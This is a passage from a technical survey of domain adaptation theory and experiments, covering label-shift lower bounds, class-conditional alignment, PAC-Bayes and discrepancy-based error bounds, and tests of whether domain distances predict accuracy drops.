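A further obstacle arises when the classes occur at different rates in the two domains. Suppose half of the source inputs and 90% of the target inputs are positive, and the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains. Any classifier on these features outputs 1 for the same share p of inputs in each domain. Its source error is at least |p − 0.5|, because the share of positive answers is off by that much, and its target error is at least |p − 0.9|. Hence

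ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ |p − 0.5| + |p − 0.9| ≥ 0.4

A classifier with no source errors is wrong on at least 40% of target inputs. For the earlier example of a disease whose infection rate falls from 20% to 2%, the lower bound is 0.18. A network with aligned features and no source errors would label 20% of the new patients infected, whereas always answering "not infected" would be wrong for only 2% of them.

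Zhao and colleagues prove a bound of this kind with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. To compute it for two distributions, take their midpoint, measure the KL divergence of each from the midpoint in base-2 logarithms, and average the two. The result lies between 0 and 1, and its square root, the JS distance, obeys the triangle inequality. Let J_Y be the JS distance between the label frequencies of the two domains and J_Z the one between their feature distributions. The proof runs as follows:

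1. Predictions depend only on the features, and processing cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The frequencies of the predicted labels in the two domains are therefore at most J_Z apart.
2. Within each domain, the frequencies of the true and the predicted labels are at most √error apart.
3. By the triangle inequality, J_Y ≤ J_Z + √ε_S(h) + √ε_T(h).
4. Two square roots √a and √b add up to at most √(2(a + b)). So if J_Y is at least J_Z, then ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ (J_Y − J_Z)².

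When 50% of the labels in one domain and 90% in the other are positive, the JS divergence between the label distributions is 0.147, so if the features match exactly, the errors on the two domains must sum to at least 0.073. The elementary argument gives a much stronger bound of 0.4. With exactly matched features, the JS bound is always at most half the elementary one, because the JS divergence never exceeds the difference in label frequencies. The elementary argument also covers partial alignment. The shares of positive predictions in the two domains can then differ by at most half the L1 distance between the feature distributions, so the bound becomes 0.4 minus that amount.

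In the two-interval example, half of the inputs in each domain are positive, so both inequalities give a lower bound of 0, but the true sum is 1. Equal label frequencies remove one source of error, but the sum can still be large.

Zhao and colleagues then trained domain-adversarial networks on four transfers between three sets of digit images. Target accuracy rose within ten iterations, then declined slowly while source accuracy kept improving. They attribute the decline to differences in how often each digit appears in the sets. The sets also differ in other ways, so these curves don't isolate the cause.

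Johansson and colleagues changed the digit frequencies directly. They used MNIST with all ten digits as the source and MNIST with more and more digits removed as the target. The images were otherwise of the same kind, so the network needed no adaptation, but the target error of domain-adversarial training rose steadily as digits were removed. If the target lacks 0, 1 and 2, a network that matches the source and target feature distributions and makes no source errors must give one of those labels to about three in ten target images.

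They also froze the features and refitted only the final layer with target labels. The resulting network performed almost as well as one trained entirely on target labels. The features had therefore kept the information about the digits, and most of the error came from assigning the source's labels to the wrong groups of target images.

### Overlap and lost information

In the experiment with missing digits, the source covers everything in the target, and plain training on the source is enough. Johansson and colleagues argue that a learner needs this kind of coverage and that equal densities are an unnecessarily strict demand. They propose a bound that penalises only missing coverage. Choose a small density c. Then

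ε_T(h) ≤ (weighted source error) + (coverage shortfall) + (information loss)

In the weighted source error, features whose source density is at least c get their importance weight, and the rest get a weight of 1. The shortfall is the amount by which the target's probability exceeds the source's where the source density is below c.

In the earlier example with a learned threshold of 0.52, using the inputs themselves as features and setting c to 0.5 makes the shortfall 0. The bound then equals the true target error of 0.025, as it did with importance weighting. If the domains are swapped, the shortfall is 0.2, the share of the target that the source does not cover.

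The information loss is the extra target error caused by features merging inputs with different labels, and merging them differently in the two domains. In the two-interval example, the weighted source error and the shortfall are both 0, and the information loss is 1. Computing the information loss requires target labels. It is zero if one can recover the input from the features, but such features cannot improve coverage. As a compromise, Johansson and colleagues suggest adding a training term that rewards features from which the network can approximately reconstruct the input.

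Adaptation can succeed even when the raw inputs of the two domains don't overlap. One common test uses MNIST as the source and MNIST-M, the same digits blended with colour photographs, as the target, so the source contains no images like those in the target. Johansson and colleagues cite target accuracies above 55% for training on the source alone, above 80% with unlabelled target images and above 95% with labelled ones. They take this as evidence that the task has features for which one labelling rule works in both domains. Such features also exist in the example with the square, but training may still pick the wrong ones.

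### Matching features within each class

One reply to these objections is to align the features class by class. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines generalised label shift as the condition that the features have the same distribution in both domains within each class, although the class frequencies may differ. Ordinary label shift requires the raw inputs to have the same distribution within each class, which is unrealistic when the source consists of drawings and the target of photographs.

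Under this condition, the source and target errors of any classifier add up to at most twice its highest error rate on any single source class. In the fever example, the classifier misses 20% of infected people and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so the limit is twice 0.2, or 0.4. The two errors were 0.12 and 0.102, which add up to 0.222. The limit can be calculated from source data alone, but it is guaranteed only while the condition holds.

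If each class has the same feature distribution in both domains but the class frequencies differ, the overall feature distributions must differ too. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore weight each source example by its class's frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source, and align the target features with the weighted source features. They estimate the weights without target labels. In the fever example, the classifier flags 80% of infected and 10% of uninfected patients. If it flags 11.4% of the new patients, the infected share q satisfies 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.114, so q is 2%. The weights are 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 for infected patients and 0.98/0.80 = 1.225 for the rest. The weighted source error is then 0.102, which equals the true target error.

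The weights helped most when the class frequencies differed most. To create such cases, Tachet des Combes and colleagues kept only 30% of the images in half of the source classes. The table gives average target accuracy for digits, VisDA (computer-generated objects to photographs) and Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles).

| Task | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial | Domain-adversarial with class weights |
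|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% |
| Digits, thinned source | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% |
| VisDA | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% |
| VisDA, thinned source | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% |
| Office-Home, thinned source | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% |

On the thinned Office-Home data, unweighted domain-adversarial training gained only half a percentage point over no adaptation. In 100 further digit tasks with varied class frequencies, the weighted version beat the unweighted one every time. All these figures are the best accuracy reached at any point during training. Someone without target labels could not tell when to stop, so they would probably do worse.

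The estimated weights are correct if generalised label shift holds, but nobody can check from unlabelled data whether it does. In the two-interval example, the classifier labels half of the target inputs 1, so the estimated weights are all 1, which is correct. The features stay aligned, the source error stays 0, and the target error stays 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that weighted alignment produces generalised label shift if the features separate the classes into the same groups in both domains. The example does not meet this condition because the classes swap places between domains.

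Other methods align the classes more directly. In conditional domain-adversarial networks, the domain classifier receives the features together with the label classifier's predictions. The target data has no true labels, so the method uses predictions instead, and confident but wrong predictions can make mismatched classes look matched. The lower bound from label frequencies also applies to this method if the combination of features and predictions has the same distribution in both domains.

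Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, proved that when label frequencies differ between domains, aligning the feature distribution of each class rules out aligning the overall feature distributions. If one domain has 50% positives and the other has 90%, and each class has the same feature distribution in both domains, the overall distributions are 50:50 and 90:10 mixtures of the same two parts. These mixtures are equal only if positives and negatives have identical feature distributions, and then the features cannot predict the label. The theorem covers any number of classes, provided that no class's feature distribution is a combination of the others. Luo and Ren also note that no choice of features can change how often a label occurs, so a learner has to correct for the difference in label frequencies by weighting.

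Researchers compared four approaches on image data, after cutting half of the source classes to between 10% and 90% of their images. Averaged over the nine settings, accuracy was 57.4% with overall alignment, 57.5% with class weights alone, 69.9% with alignment within classes and 71.4% with both class weights and alignment within classes. Most of the gain came from alignment within classes, which relied on predicted target labels. The predictions were evidently good enough on these tasks after a warm-up period of training on the source alone.

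### The state of the method in 2025 and 2026

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 no longer treat overall alignment as sufficient. For instance, the 2026 bound by Yeom and colleagues separates class frequencies from distances within each class, as generalised label shift does. The lower limit on error in the 2025 paper on the hardness of adaptation also applies to networks with aligned features, because alignment uses only the two samples the learner already has and so cannot reduce uncertainty about the target labels.

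Domain-adversarial training is still a usable heuristic, though its gains range from large on some image tasks to almost none on product reviews. After such training, a low estimated divergence is weak evidence that the domains are alike, because the network was trained to produce it. Some later error bounds for single classifiers also fail on these features. Checking whether the training helped requires comparing the network with one trained without alignment. Only the target inputs where the two networks give different answers need labels, because their accuracy can't differ on the rest.

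## 2019 to 2026: whether the bounds and distances predict measured error

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1.2 for one target domain and 1.5 for another guarantees nothing about either, but the classifier may still lose more accuracy on the second. Experiments therefore test the theory in two ways. Some compute the bounds and compare them with the measured error. Others check only whether classifiers lose more accuracy when the distance between the domains is larger.

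Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, compared 25 published bounds and found that none of the original papers had computed its bound in full. Some had computed single terms, generally for classifiers simpler than neural networks.

### Obstacles to computing a bound

Of the 25 bounds, 22 contain a term that requires target labels, even if covariate shift and overlap hold. This term is usually the joint error λ or a variant of it. Bounding λ from above is no easier, because it requires finding a classifier that does well in both domains, which is the learner's original problem.

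Three bounds remain. The first is the importance-weighting bound of Cortes and colleagues. The bound of Zhang, Zhang and Ye (2012) adds a distance between the domains to the source error. The PAC-Bayes bound of Germain and others (2016) multiplies part of the source error by the largest importance weight.

Nobody can compute some of the terms in these bounds for neural networks. One is the HΔH-divergence, which requires a search over all pairs of classifiers in H. A partial search gives a value too low for an upper bound. Others are the measures of the richness of H in the bounds of Cortes and Zhang. The VC dimension could replace those measures, but for common kinds of network it grows at least as fast as the number of weights times the number of layers. For the linear review classifier, a VC dimension of only 1,601 produced a sampling term of 9.3.

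### PAC-Bayes bounds and priors learned from data

Breitholtz and Johansson therefore put all the bounds they tested into PAC-Bayes form. Such a bound covers a randomised classifier that draws from a distribution ρ over H. It replaces the richness of H with the distance between ρ, called the posterior, and a distribution π, called the prior, which must not depend on the data used to evaluate the bound. Within one domain, for a sample of m labelled examples and any γ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

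error of ρ ≤ (1/γ) × (error of ρ on the sample) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m)

For a network, π and ρ are normal distributions centred on two sets of weights, with the same variance in every direction. The KL divergence between them is then the squared distance between the two sets of weights divided by twice the variance.

Suppose a network has 60,000 weights and the variance is 0.03. If training moves each weight by 0.1 from the centre of the prior, the squared distance is 600 and the KL divergence is 10,000. With 20,000 examples and γ = 1/2, the last term is 1.0, so the bound is vacuous even without a change of domain. If each weight moves by only 0.01, the KL divergence is 100 and the term is 0.01. A prior centred on the random initial weights leads to the first case, because training quickly moves the weights far from their initial values.

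A data-dependent prior starts closer to the trained network. Breitholtz and Johansson built theirs with a method from Dziugaite and others (2021):

1. Split the labelled source sample at random into a share α, for example 30%, and the rest.
2. Initialise a network at random and train it on the first share for one epoch (one pass through the data). Its weights become the centre of the prior.
3. Continue training the same network on the whole source sample, here for five epochs. Its weights become the centre of the posterior.
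4. Give both normal distributions the same variance.
5. Compute the bound on the rest of the sample, which played no part in step 2.

The theorem allows the posterior to depend on all the data, so step 3 may use the examples later used to evaluate the bound. A larger α gives a better prior but leaves fewer examples for step 5. In the experiments, the bound grew again when α was large.

### Four bounds on two image tasks

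Breitholtz and Johansson tested four bounds, which treat the change of domain in different ways.

- The importance-weighting bound weights each source error by the importance weight of its input.
- The multiplicative bound is the 2016 bound by Germain and others. Unlabelled target inputs give an estimate of half the probability that two draws from ρ disagree. The rest of the average error, the probability that both are wrong, is at most the largest weight times its value in the source.
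- The additive bound, from an earlier paper by Germain and others (2013), adds to the source error the size of the change in each of these two quantities. The change in shared mistakes requires target labels, which Breitholtz and Johansson supplied for the sake of the analysis.
- The MMD bound adds the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference between the domains in the average of any function from a family of smooth functions. It assumes that the classifier's expected error, as a function of the input, is bounded by a function in that family.

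The importance-weighting bound follows from the single-domain theorem, which requires losses between 0 and 1. A weighted loss can be as large as the largest weight M, so one divides it by M, applies the theorem and multiplies the result by M:

target error of ρ ≤ (1/γ) × (weighted error of ρ on the source sample) + M × (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m)

M was about 11 in both experiments. For the network with 60,000 weights, a weighted error of 5% and δ = 0.05, the bound is 11.1 if each weight moves by 0.1 and 0.21 if each moves by 0.01. Without a shift, M would be 1 and the bound for moves of 0.01 would be 0.11. The change of domain therefore multiplies any looseness already in the sampling term.

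The first task mixed handwritten digits from MNIST with their photo-blended versions from MNIST-M. The classifier had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The source received one twelfth of the MNIST-M images of a 0 and eleven twelfths of the MNIST images of a 0. The share from MNIST-M rose by one twelfth with each successive digit, and the remaining images formed the target. The largest weight is on the MNIST-M images of a 0, which are 11 times as common in the target as in the source.

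In the second task, the classifier had to recognise chest X-rays with no finding. The source contained the CheXpert collection and 20% of the ChestX-ray14 collection, 246,072 images in total. The target was the other 89,696 ChestX-ray14 images. The weight of a ChestX-ray14 image is 4 × 246,072/89,696, or about 11.

All four bounds exceeded 1 on both tasks without data-dependent priors, and some fell below 1 with them. The additive bound was the lowest overall, but it relied on target labels. The importance-weighting bound was nearly as low, and was the lowest of those that need no target labels.

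The term that dominates depends on the bound and on the stage of training. With data-dependent priors, the KL divergence was very small early in training, because the posterior starts from the prior's weights. It came to dominate as training moved the posterior away from them. In the multiplicative and importance-weighting bounds, the factor of 11 enlarged the KL divergence. The distance between the input distributions dominated the MMD bound early in training, and no choice of classifier could lower it, because Breitholtz and Johansson computed it on the inputs. The unobservable change in shared mistakes could make up most of the additive bound when the KL divergence was small.

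These conditions were favourable because Breitholtz and Johansson built the domains themselves and so knew the exact weights, which others would have to estimate. The source also contained examples of every kind of target image. On the X-ray task, this meant about 22,400 labelled images from the target's own collection. Holding out that many images from training would be enough to estimate the classifier's target error to within 1 percentage point by Hoeffding's inequality, without an adaptation bound. A more typical test is to train a classifier on photographs of house numbers and use it on handwritten digits, where overlap fails and the importance-weighting bound does not apply.

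The bounds were also a poor guide to when to stop training, because the lowest bound did not coincide with the lowest target error. They tended to be lower for network designs that did well on the target, but Breitholtz and Johansson consider that evidence inconclusive. The guarantee covers the randomised classifier, not the single trained network that people would use.

### Distances between kinds of text

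The second kind of experiment uses a distance as a predictor. For *To Annotate or Not?*, Elsahar and Gallé (2019) collected reviews from 21 Amazon product categories, the business-review site Yelp and the film site IMDB. They trained on each of the 23 domains and tested on the other 22, which gave 506 shifts, compared with four sources and one target in the 2007 review experiment. For part-of-speech tagging, they had 8 domains and 56 shifts.

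They estimated half the H-divergence with a domain classifier, using the text itself in one version and the last-layer features of the network trained for the task in the other. For each source, they fitted a straight line between this estimate and the measured drop in accuracy on other domains, then used the line to predict the drop on a new target. This requires no labels from the target, but it does require labelled test sets from other domains. The prediction has no guarantee, because the new target may not follow the same pattern.

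| Prediction based on | Average error, sentiment | Average error, tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop on the other domains (no distance) | 5.2 points | 1.06 points |
| Domain classifier on the text | 2.51 points | 1.24 points |
| Domain classifier on the task network's features | 2.15 points | 0.89 points |

On sentiment, the distance cut the prediction error by more than half. On tagging, where accuracy changed little between domains, the distance computed from the text did worse than always predicting the average drop, and the distance computed from features did only slightly better than the average. Elsahar and Gallé describe all their measures as clear improvements on the average, but the tagging figures do not support this. They also found that three labelled domains were enough for acceptable predictions on the reviews and the tagging data.

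The relation also differed between source domains, so a single line would not fit all classifiers. Each newly trained classifier therefore needs its own evaluation on the labelled domains.

Elsahar and Gallé then added one marker word to the start of every source review and a different one to every target review, neither related to whether the review was positive. A domain classifier could then separate any two domains perfectly, so the text-based estimate was 1 for every pair. A line fitted to a constant can only predict the average drop, and the text-based prediction had the same average error as the baseline, 4.35 points. The distance from features had a slightly larger error, 4.6 points, although the markers affected it less in deeper networks, whose last layers may have learned to ignore them. Predictions from the drop in the model's confidence had an error of about 2.9 points.

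This experiment reproduces, in a trained network, the earlier case of source inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, where the divergence was at its maximum and the target error was zero. Such markers also occur naturally in real text. Elsahar and Gallé mention the "To:" field in newsgroup posts, which helps identify the domain but is arguably irrelevant to finding people's names.

Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, compared 12 distances over 130 shifts. They used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, for tagging, finding names in text and classifying sentiment. The table gives the correlation between distance and drop in performance for six of the distances.

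| Distance | Tagging | Finding names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Rényi divergence of word frequencies | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.716 |
| MMD (best version for finding names) | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.378 | 0.463 | 0.448 |
| Cosine distance | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

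No distance was best on all three tasks. If these are ordinary linear correlations, the best distance for each task accounts for about half of the variation in the drop on sentiment and about a quarter on the other two. Kashyap and colleagues warn against cosine distance and recommend the domain classifier as a reliable indicator, but "reliable" seems too strong for correlations between 0.43 and 0.54. Such a distance may help decide which of many new domains to label first, but it predicts the drop in any one of them poorly.

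The sentiment figures are also based on only 20 ordered pairs, drawn from five kinds of review. Kashyap and colleagues found that their data sets did not form separate groups in DistilBERT's features. Many texts lay closer to another data set than to their own, so a single distance between two data sets may average over several domains.

### Distances between sets of images

In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) made their own domains from labelled images held out from the training set. They replaced the backgrounds with pieces of other photographs and applied random changes such as rotation and altered colours. Because the images kept their labels, Deng and Zheng could measure a classifier's accuracy on each altered set. They produced 3,000 such sets for digits and 1,600 for photographs of 12 kinds of object.

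The distance measure was the Fréchet distance on the classifier's internal features, which is the squared distance between the two average feature vectors plus a term that compares how the features spread around those averages. Across the altered sets, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91, where −1 would mean that every increase in distance came with a fall in accuracy. This is much stronger than any correlation in the text experiments. But the altered sets were all made from the same images, so a larger distance mostly meant heavier damage to those images.

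Deng and Zheng then fitted two predictors to the altered sets and tested them on five real data sets. The first was a linear fit that predicted accuracy from the distance. The second was a small neural network that also took the mean and spread of the features as input.

| Test set | Measured accuracy | Predicted from distance alone | Predicted from distance, mean and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 25.46% | 26.28% | 27.52% |
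| Postal digits (USPS) | 64.08% | 50.14% | 64.11% |
| Pascal photographs | 86.13% | 83.87% | 87.76% |
| ImageNet photographs | 88.83% | 83.19% | 91.82% |
| Caltech photographs | 93.40% | 79.77% | 89.39% |

The distance separated the easy digit set from the hard one, but it ranked the three photograph sets in reverse order of accuracy. The classifier was most accurate on Caltech, where the distance predicted the lowest accuracy. Deng and Zheng explain that Caltech images show a prominent object against a plain background, so they are easy to classify but very unlike the cluttered training photographs. Three data sets are few, but they show how a target can be far from the training data because it is easier to classify.

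The second predictor did better, probably because some altered sets also combined plain backgrounds with high accuracy. Neither predictor used labels from the test sets, but both needed a large labelled collection of artificial shifts and assumed that real changes resemble them. Deng and Zheng point out that if a target had different classes or consisted of deliberately misleading images, the predictors would still give an estimate that looks reliable but could be badly wrong.

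*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) tested the Fréchet distance, MMD and a domain-classifier distance as inputs to a regression that predicts accuracy on an unseen distribution. The change in the classifier's average confidence from the training distribution to the new one captured much of the information about both artificial and natural shifts. *K-means Clustering Based Feature Consistency Alignment for Label-free Model Evaluation* (2023) notes that regressions of this kind rely on labelled data from several target domains. Predicting accuracy on a new domain without labels therefore still requires labels from other domains.

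### Many classifiers on one pair of domains

The experiments above compare many pairs of domains. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) kept the pair fixed and compared many classifiers. The distance between the two input distributions is then the same for every classifier, so it cannot explain why some lose more accuracy than others. A bound of the form "the two accuracies differ by at most d" allows each classifier any target accuracy within d of its source accuracy.

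Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and logistic regression to large image networks, and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. They rescaled both axes with the probit function, which turns an accuracy into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. For many pairs of source and target data, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 images and tested on a new set collected in the same way, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation across 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4% across 162 models. Changing the amount of training data, the training time or the model size moved a model along the same line.

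The line generally differs from the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal. Suppose a line has slope 1 and lies 0.5 below the diagonal in probit units. A model with a source accuracy of 95% then has a target accuracy of 87%, and one with 85% has 70%. The first model is more accurate on both source and target, and its accuracy drops by 8 points rather than 15.

Where such a line exists, source accuracy is enough to rank classifiers by target accuracy. Predicting a classifier's target accuracy also requires the line's slope and intercept, and estimating these requires testing at least two other models on labelled target data. Miller and colleagues did not derive the slope and intercept from a distance between the domains.

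The linear relationship between source and target accuracy does not always hold. In Camelyon17, a classifier must detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove these differences. Strong alterations of the training images reduced them, but pretraining on ImageNet did not make source accuracy a better predictor of target accuracy.

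Models with the same source accuracy on the same pair of hospitals thus had target errors from 5% to 50%. No formula that combines only the source error with a distance between the raw input distributions could give these models different predictions. Miller and colleagues also found that adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images broke the pattern. On photographs from wildlife cameras, they found that models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch. The line for models trained from scratch accounted for only 53.6% of the variation.

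### Splitting a drop by its cause

A distance between inputs can only register a change in the inputs, so it matters how much of a measured drop comes from that. With labelled target data one can split the drop. Let ε_mid be the error that the classifier would make on target inputs if the source domain's labelling function applied to them. Then

ε_T(h) − ε_S(h) = (ε_mid − ε_S(h)) + (ε_T(h) − ε_mid)

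The first bracket is the effect of the changed inputs, and the second is the effect of the changed labelling function. The quantity ε_mid is defined only if overlap holds.

In the earlier fever example, the infection rate falls from 20% to 2%, and the classifier's error falls from 12% to 10.2%. If the labelling function had stayed the same, the error on the new patients would be 8.5%. The change in inputs lowers the error by 3.5 percentage points, and the change in the labelling function raises it by 1.7.

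The split between inputs and labelling function depends on which changes first. If the labelling function changes first, the error on the old patients with the new function is 0.210, so the change of function raises the error by 9.0 points and the change of inputs then lowers it by 10.8. Both orders give the same total, and nothing in the data makes either split the right one. A claim that a certain share of a drop is due to the inputs is therefore incomplete without the order used.

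*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) used a coarser split, by type of answer, such as names or dates. It used new test sets for SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model answers questions about a passage. The score is F1, which here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. The calculation kept a model's score on each answer type fixed and changed only how often each type occurs. If a model scores 90 on one type and 70 on another, and the share of the second type rises from 20% to 40%, the predicted score falls from 86 to 82.

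The calculation explained little of the real loss. On one of the new test sets, models lost 14.0 points on average, far more than predicted from the answer types. Most of the loss therefore arose within answer types, where either the passages and questions or the standard for a correct answer could have changed. Models lost less on questions where the human labellers agreed, so the questions' difficulty or ambiguity probably contributed.

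Average drops can also hide differences in difficulty between domains. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) varied the frequency of each label between domains, for example the share of questions that have no answer in the passage, which are typically harder. The average drop over all domain pairs stayed low because shifts to easier domains offset shifts to harder ones, but the worst drops grew considerably. A symmetric distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish a shift to a harder domain from the reverse shift.

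### Tests in 2026

Two 2026 tests discussed earlier give weaker evidence that distances predict error than the best results above. For BERT and RoBERTa, the shift in the words the models relied on correlated weakly at best with their loss of F1.

Poudel's penalty, built from the HΔH-divergence, had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the measured gap between training and later error on 25 years of global stock indices when it was given the share of crisis data that later occurred. With the training data alone, it had no significant correlation. A domain classifier could tell crisis periods from non-crisis periods, but this did not predict how much crisis data would come next.

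The correlations found in the earlier text experiments may not hold for the large language models in use in 2026, because those experiments used recurrent networks and DistilBERT, which are much smaller. Pretraining on much more varied text probably also changes which inputs are unfamiliar to a model, and distance from the task's training set does not measure that change.

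## 2019 to 2026: bounds for the one classifier in use

Half the HΔH-divergence is the largest gap between the domains in how often a pair of classifiers in H disagrees. Someone using a classifier only needs to know that classifier's error. In the earlier threshold example, the learned threshold was 0.52, but the 0.2 that the divergence added to the bound came from thresholds at 0 and 0.2, which nobody would use. Bounds from 2019 onwards fix the classifier in use as one of the pair and take the largest gap over choices of the other.

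### Fixing one of the two classifiers

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, define the disparity discrepancy of a classifier h as

d_h = the largest value of Pr_T[h′(x) ≠ h(x)] − Pr_S[h′(x) ≠ h(x)] over all h′ in H

Without the absolute value, only partners that disagree with h more often on the target than on the source count. The choice h′ = h gives 0, so d_h is never negative. The bound is

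ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d_h + λ

The proof is the same as for the joint-error bound, with one change. The earlier proof bounded the gap for h and h*, the best joint classifier, by the largest gap for any pair in H. Here h stays fixed and only h′ varies over H, which is enough because h* is one of the candidates for h′.

In the example, the source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the target inputs are uniform on [0.2, 1] and the correct threshold is 0.5. For a classifier with threshold 0.52, the gap between source and target disagreement is largest when it is compared with threshold 1. The two classifiers disagree on 48% of source inputs and 60% of target inputs, so d_h is 0.12 and the bound falls from 0.22 to 0.14. The true target error is 0.025.

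The gain is larger in the example with source inputs on [0.4, 0.6], target inputs on the rest of [0, 1] and a learned threshold of 0.51. The joint-error bound was 1.05 there because thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6 together separate the two domains perfectly. But no other threshold disagrees with 0.51 on much of the target without also disagreeing on much of the source. The threshold 1 disagrees with 0.51 on 50% of target inputs and 45% of source inputs, so d_h is 0.05 and the bound is 0.10.

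### Training with a margin

Zhang and colleagues wanted a bound that a network could be trained to minimise. A network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin on an input is half the difference between the score of the right label and the highest other score. The margin loss is 1 if the margin is zero or negative, 0 if it is at least ρ, and falls linearly in between. A correct prediction with a margin below ρ still adds to the loss, so the margin loss is never smaller than the error.

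The margin disparity discrepancy replaces each disagreement in d_h with the margin loss of h′, measured against the label that h gives. The bound keeps its form. A larger margin ρ lowers the sampling terms, which have ρ in the denominator, but makes the margin loss harder to reduce. One sampling term also contains the factor 2k², where k is the number of classes, which is 1,922 for a data set of office objects with 31 classes.

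To train with this bound, Zhang and colleagues add a second classifier to the network. It learns to give the same labels as the first on source inputs and different labels on target inputs, while the feature extractor learns features that prevent the second classifier from doing this. On Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles, average accuracy was 46.1% without adaptation, 57.6% with domain-adversarial training and 68.1% with their method.

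They also trained the second classifier on one pair of domains without training the feature extractor against it. The discrepancy soon reached 1, which makes the bound vacuous. Fixing h therefore doesn't guarantee a useful bound when h′ can be any classifier a small network can represent. A low discrepancy after full training is again partly a result of the training.

### Leaving out classifiers that fail on the source

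The threshold 1 in the first example is wrong on half of the source inputs, so it is a poor candidate for the true rule. The proof needs only h*, whose source error is at most λ. *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2020) therefore restricts h′ to classifiers in H with a source error of at most r. If r is larger than λ, these include h* and the proof still works. The table compares the resulting bound, for r = 0.1, with the earlier ones in three examples where λ is 0.

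| Source and target inputs | HΔH-divergence | Disparity discrepancy | Localised, r = 0.1 | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] to [0.2, 1], threshold 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| [0.4, 0.6] to the rest of [0, 1], threshold 0.51 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| [0.2, 1] to [0, 1], all labels 0, threshold 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last row does not improve because the classifier is wrong on every target input that the source does not cover, and the bound was already exact.

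The localised discrepancy also depends on the direction of transfer. Suppose one domain is uniform on [0.4, 0.6] and the other on [0, 1], with the correct threshold at 0.5. Thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6 disagree on all inputs of the narrow domain and on 20% of those of the wide one, so half the HΔH-divergence is 0.8 in both directions. Zhang and colleagues compare only pairs of classifiers with a source error of at most r, here 0.05. From the narrow domain to the wide one, the localised discrepancy is 0, because any two such thresholds disagree less often on the target than on the source. In the other direction, thresholds at 0.45 and 0.55 both meet this limit, and they disagree on 10% of source inputs and 50% of target inputs, so the localised discrepancy is 0.4.

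The weak point is the choice of r, because the theorem does not apply when λ is larger than r, and λ depends on target labels. Examples 7 and 8, from the 2010 impossibility proofs, have the same source data and target inputs. In both, the source-trained threshold is 0.7, with a source error of 0.1. For r = 0.15, only thresholds between 0.65 and 0.75 qualify. They all label every target input 0, so the localised discrepancy is 0. In Example 8, λ is 0.1, the bound is 0.2 and the target error is 0. In Example 7, λ is 0.2, so the theorem does not apply. The formula would give 0.3, but the target error is 1.

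With r = 0.25, the threshold 1 also qualifies. The discrepancy rises to 0.7 and the bound in Example 7 to 1.0, which is correct but vacuous. Zhang and colleagues call a larger r safer, though it gives a larger discrepancy. We can't tell from the data how large r needs to be.

### An identity in place of the joint error

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, remove λ by comparing h with the true labels. They assume that one labelling function y* gives the correct label of every input in both domains. The disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers is

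Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)

where ε_T(h, h′) and ε_S(h, h′) are the probabilities that they disagree on a target and on a source input. Then, for every classifier h,

ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*)

The proof uses the fact that disagreeing with y* is the same as being wrong. Therefore ε_T(h, y*) = ε_T(h) and ε_S(h, y*) = ε_S(h), so Δ(h, y*) is the difference between the two errors.

The identity has no slack, but computing Δ(h, y*) requires target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore replace y* with a critic, a second classifier trained to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. They assume that the critic h′ satisfies

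Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′)

They argue that the critic is trained to make h fail, while the true labels were not chosen to do so. If the critic class contains y*, the best critic satisfies the assumption automatically. If y* is more complicated than any critic in the class, the assumption is that the best critic is still at least as damaging to h as y*.

The largest value of Δ(h, h′) over h′ in H is the disparity discrepancy of 2019. The assumption about the critic replaces λ. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) extends the bound to domains with different labelling functions. It uses h* in place of y* and adds λ back to the bound.

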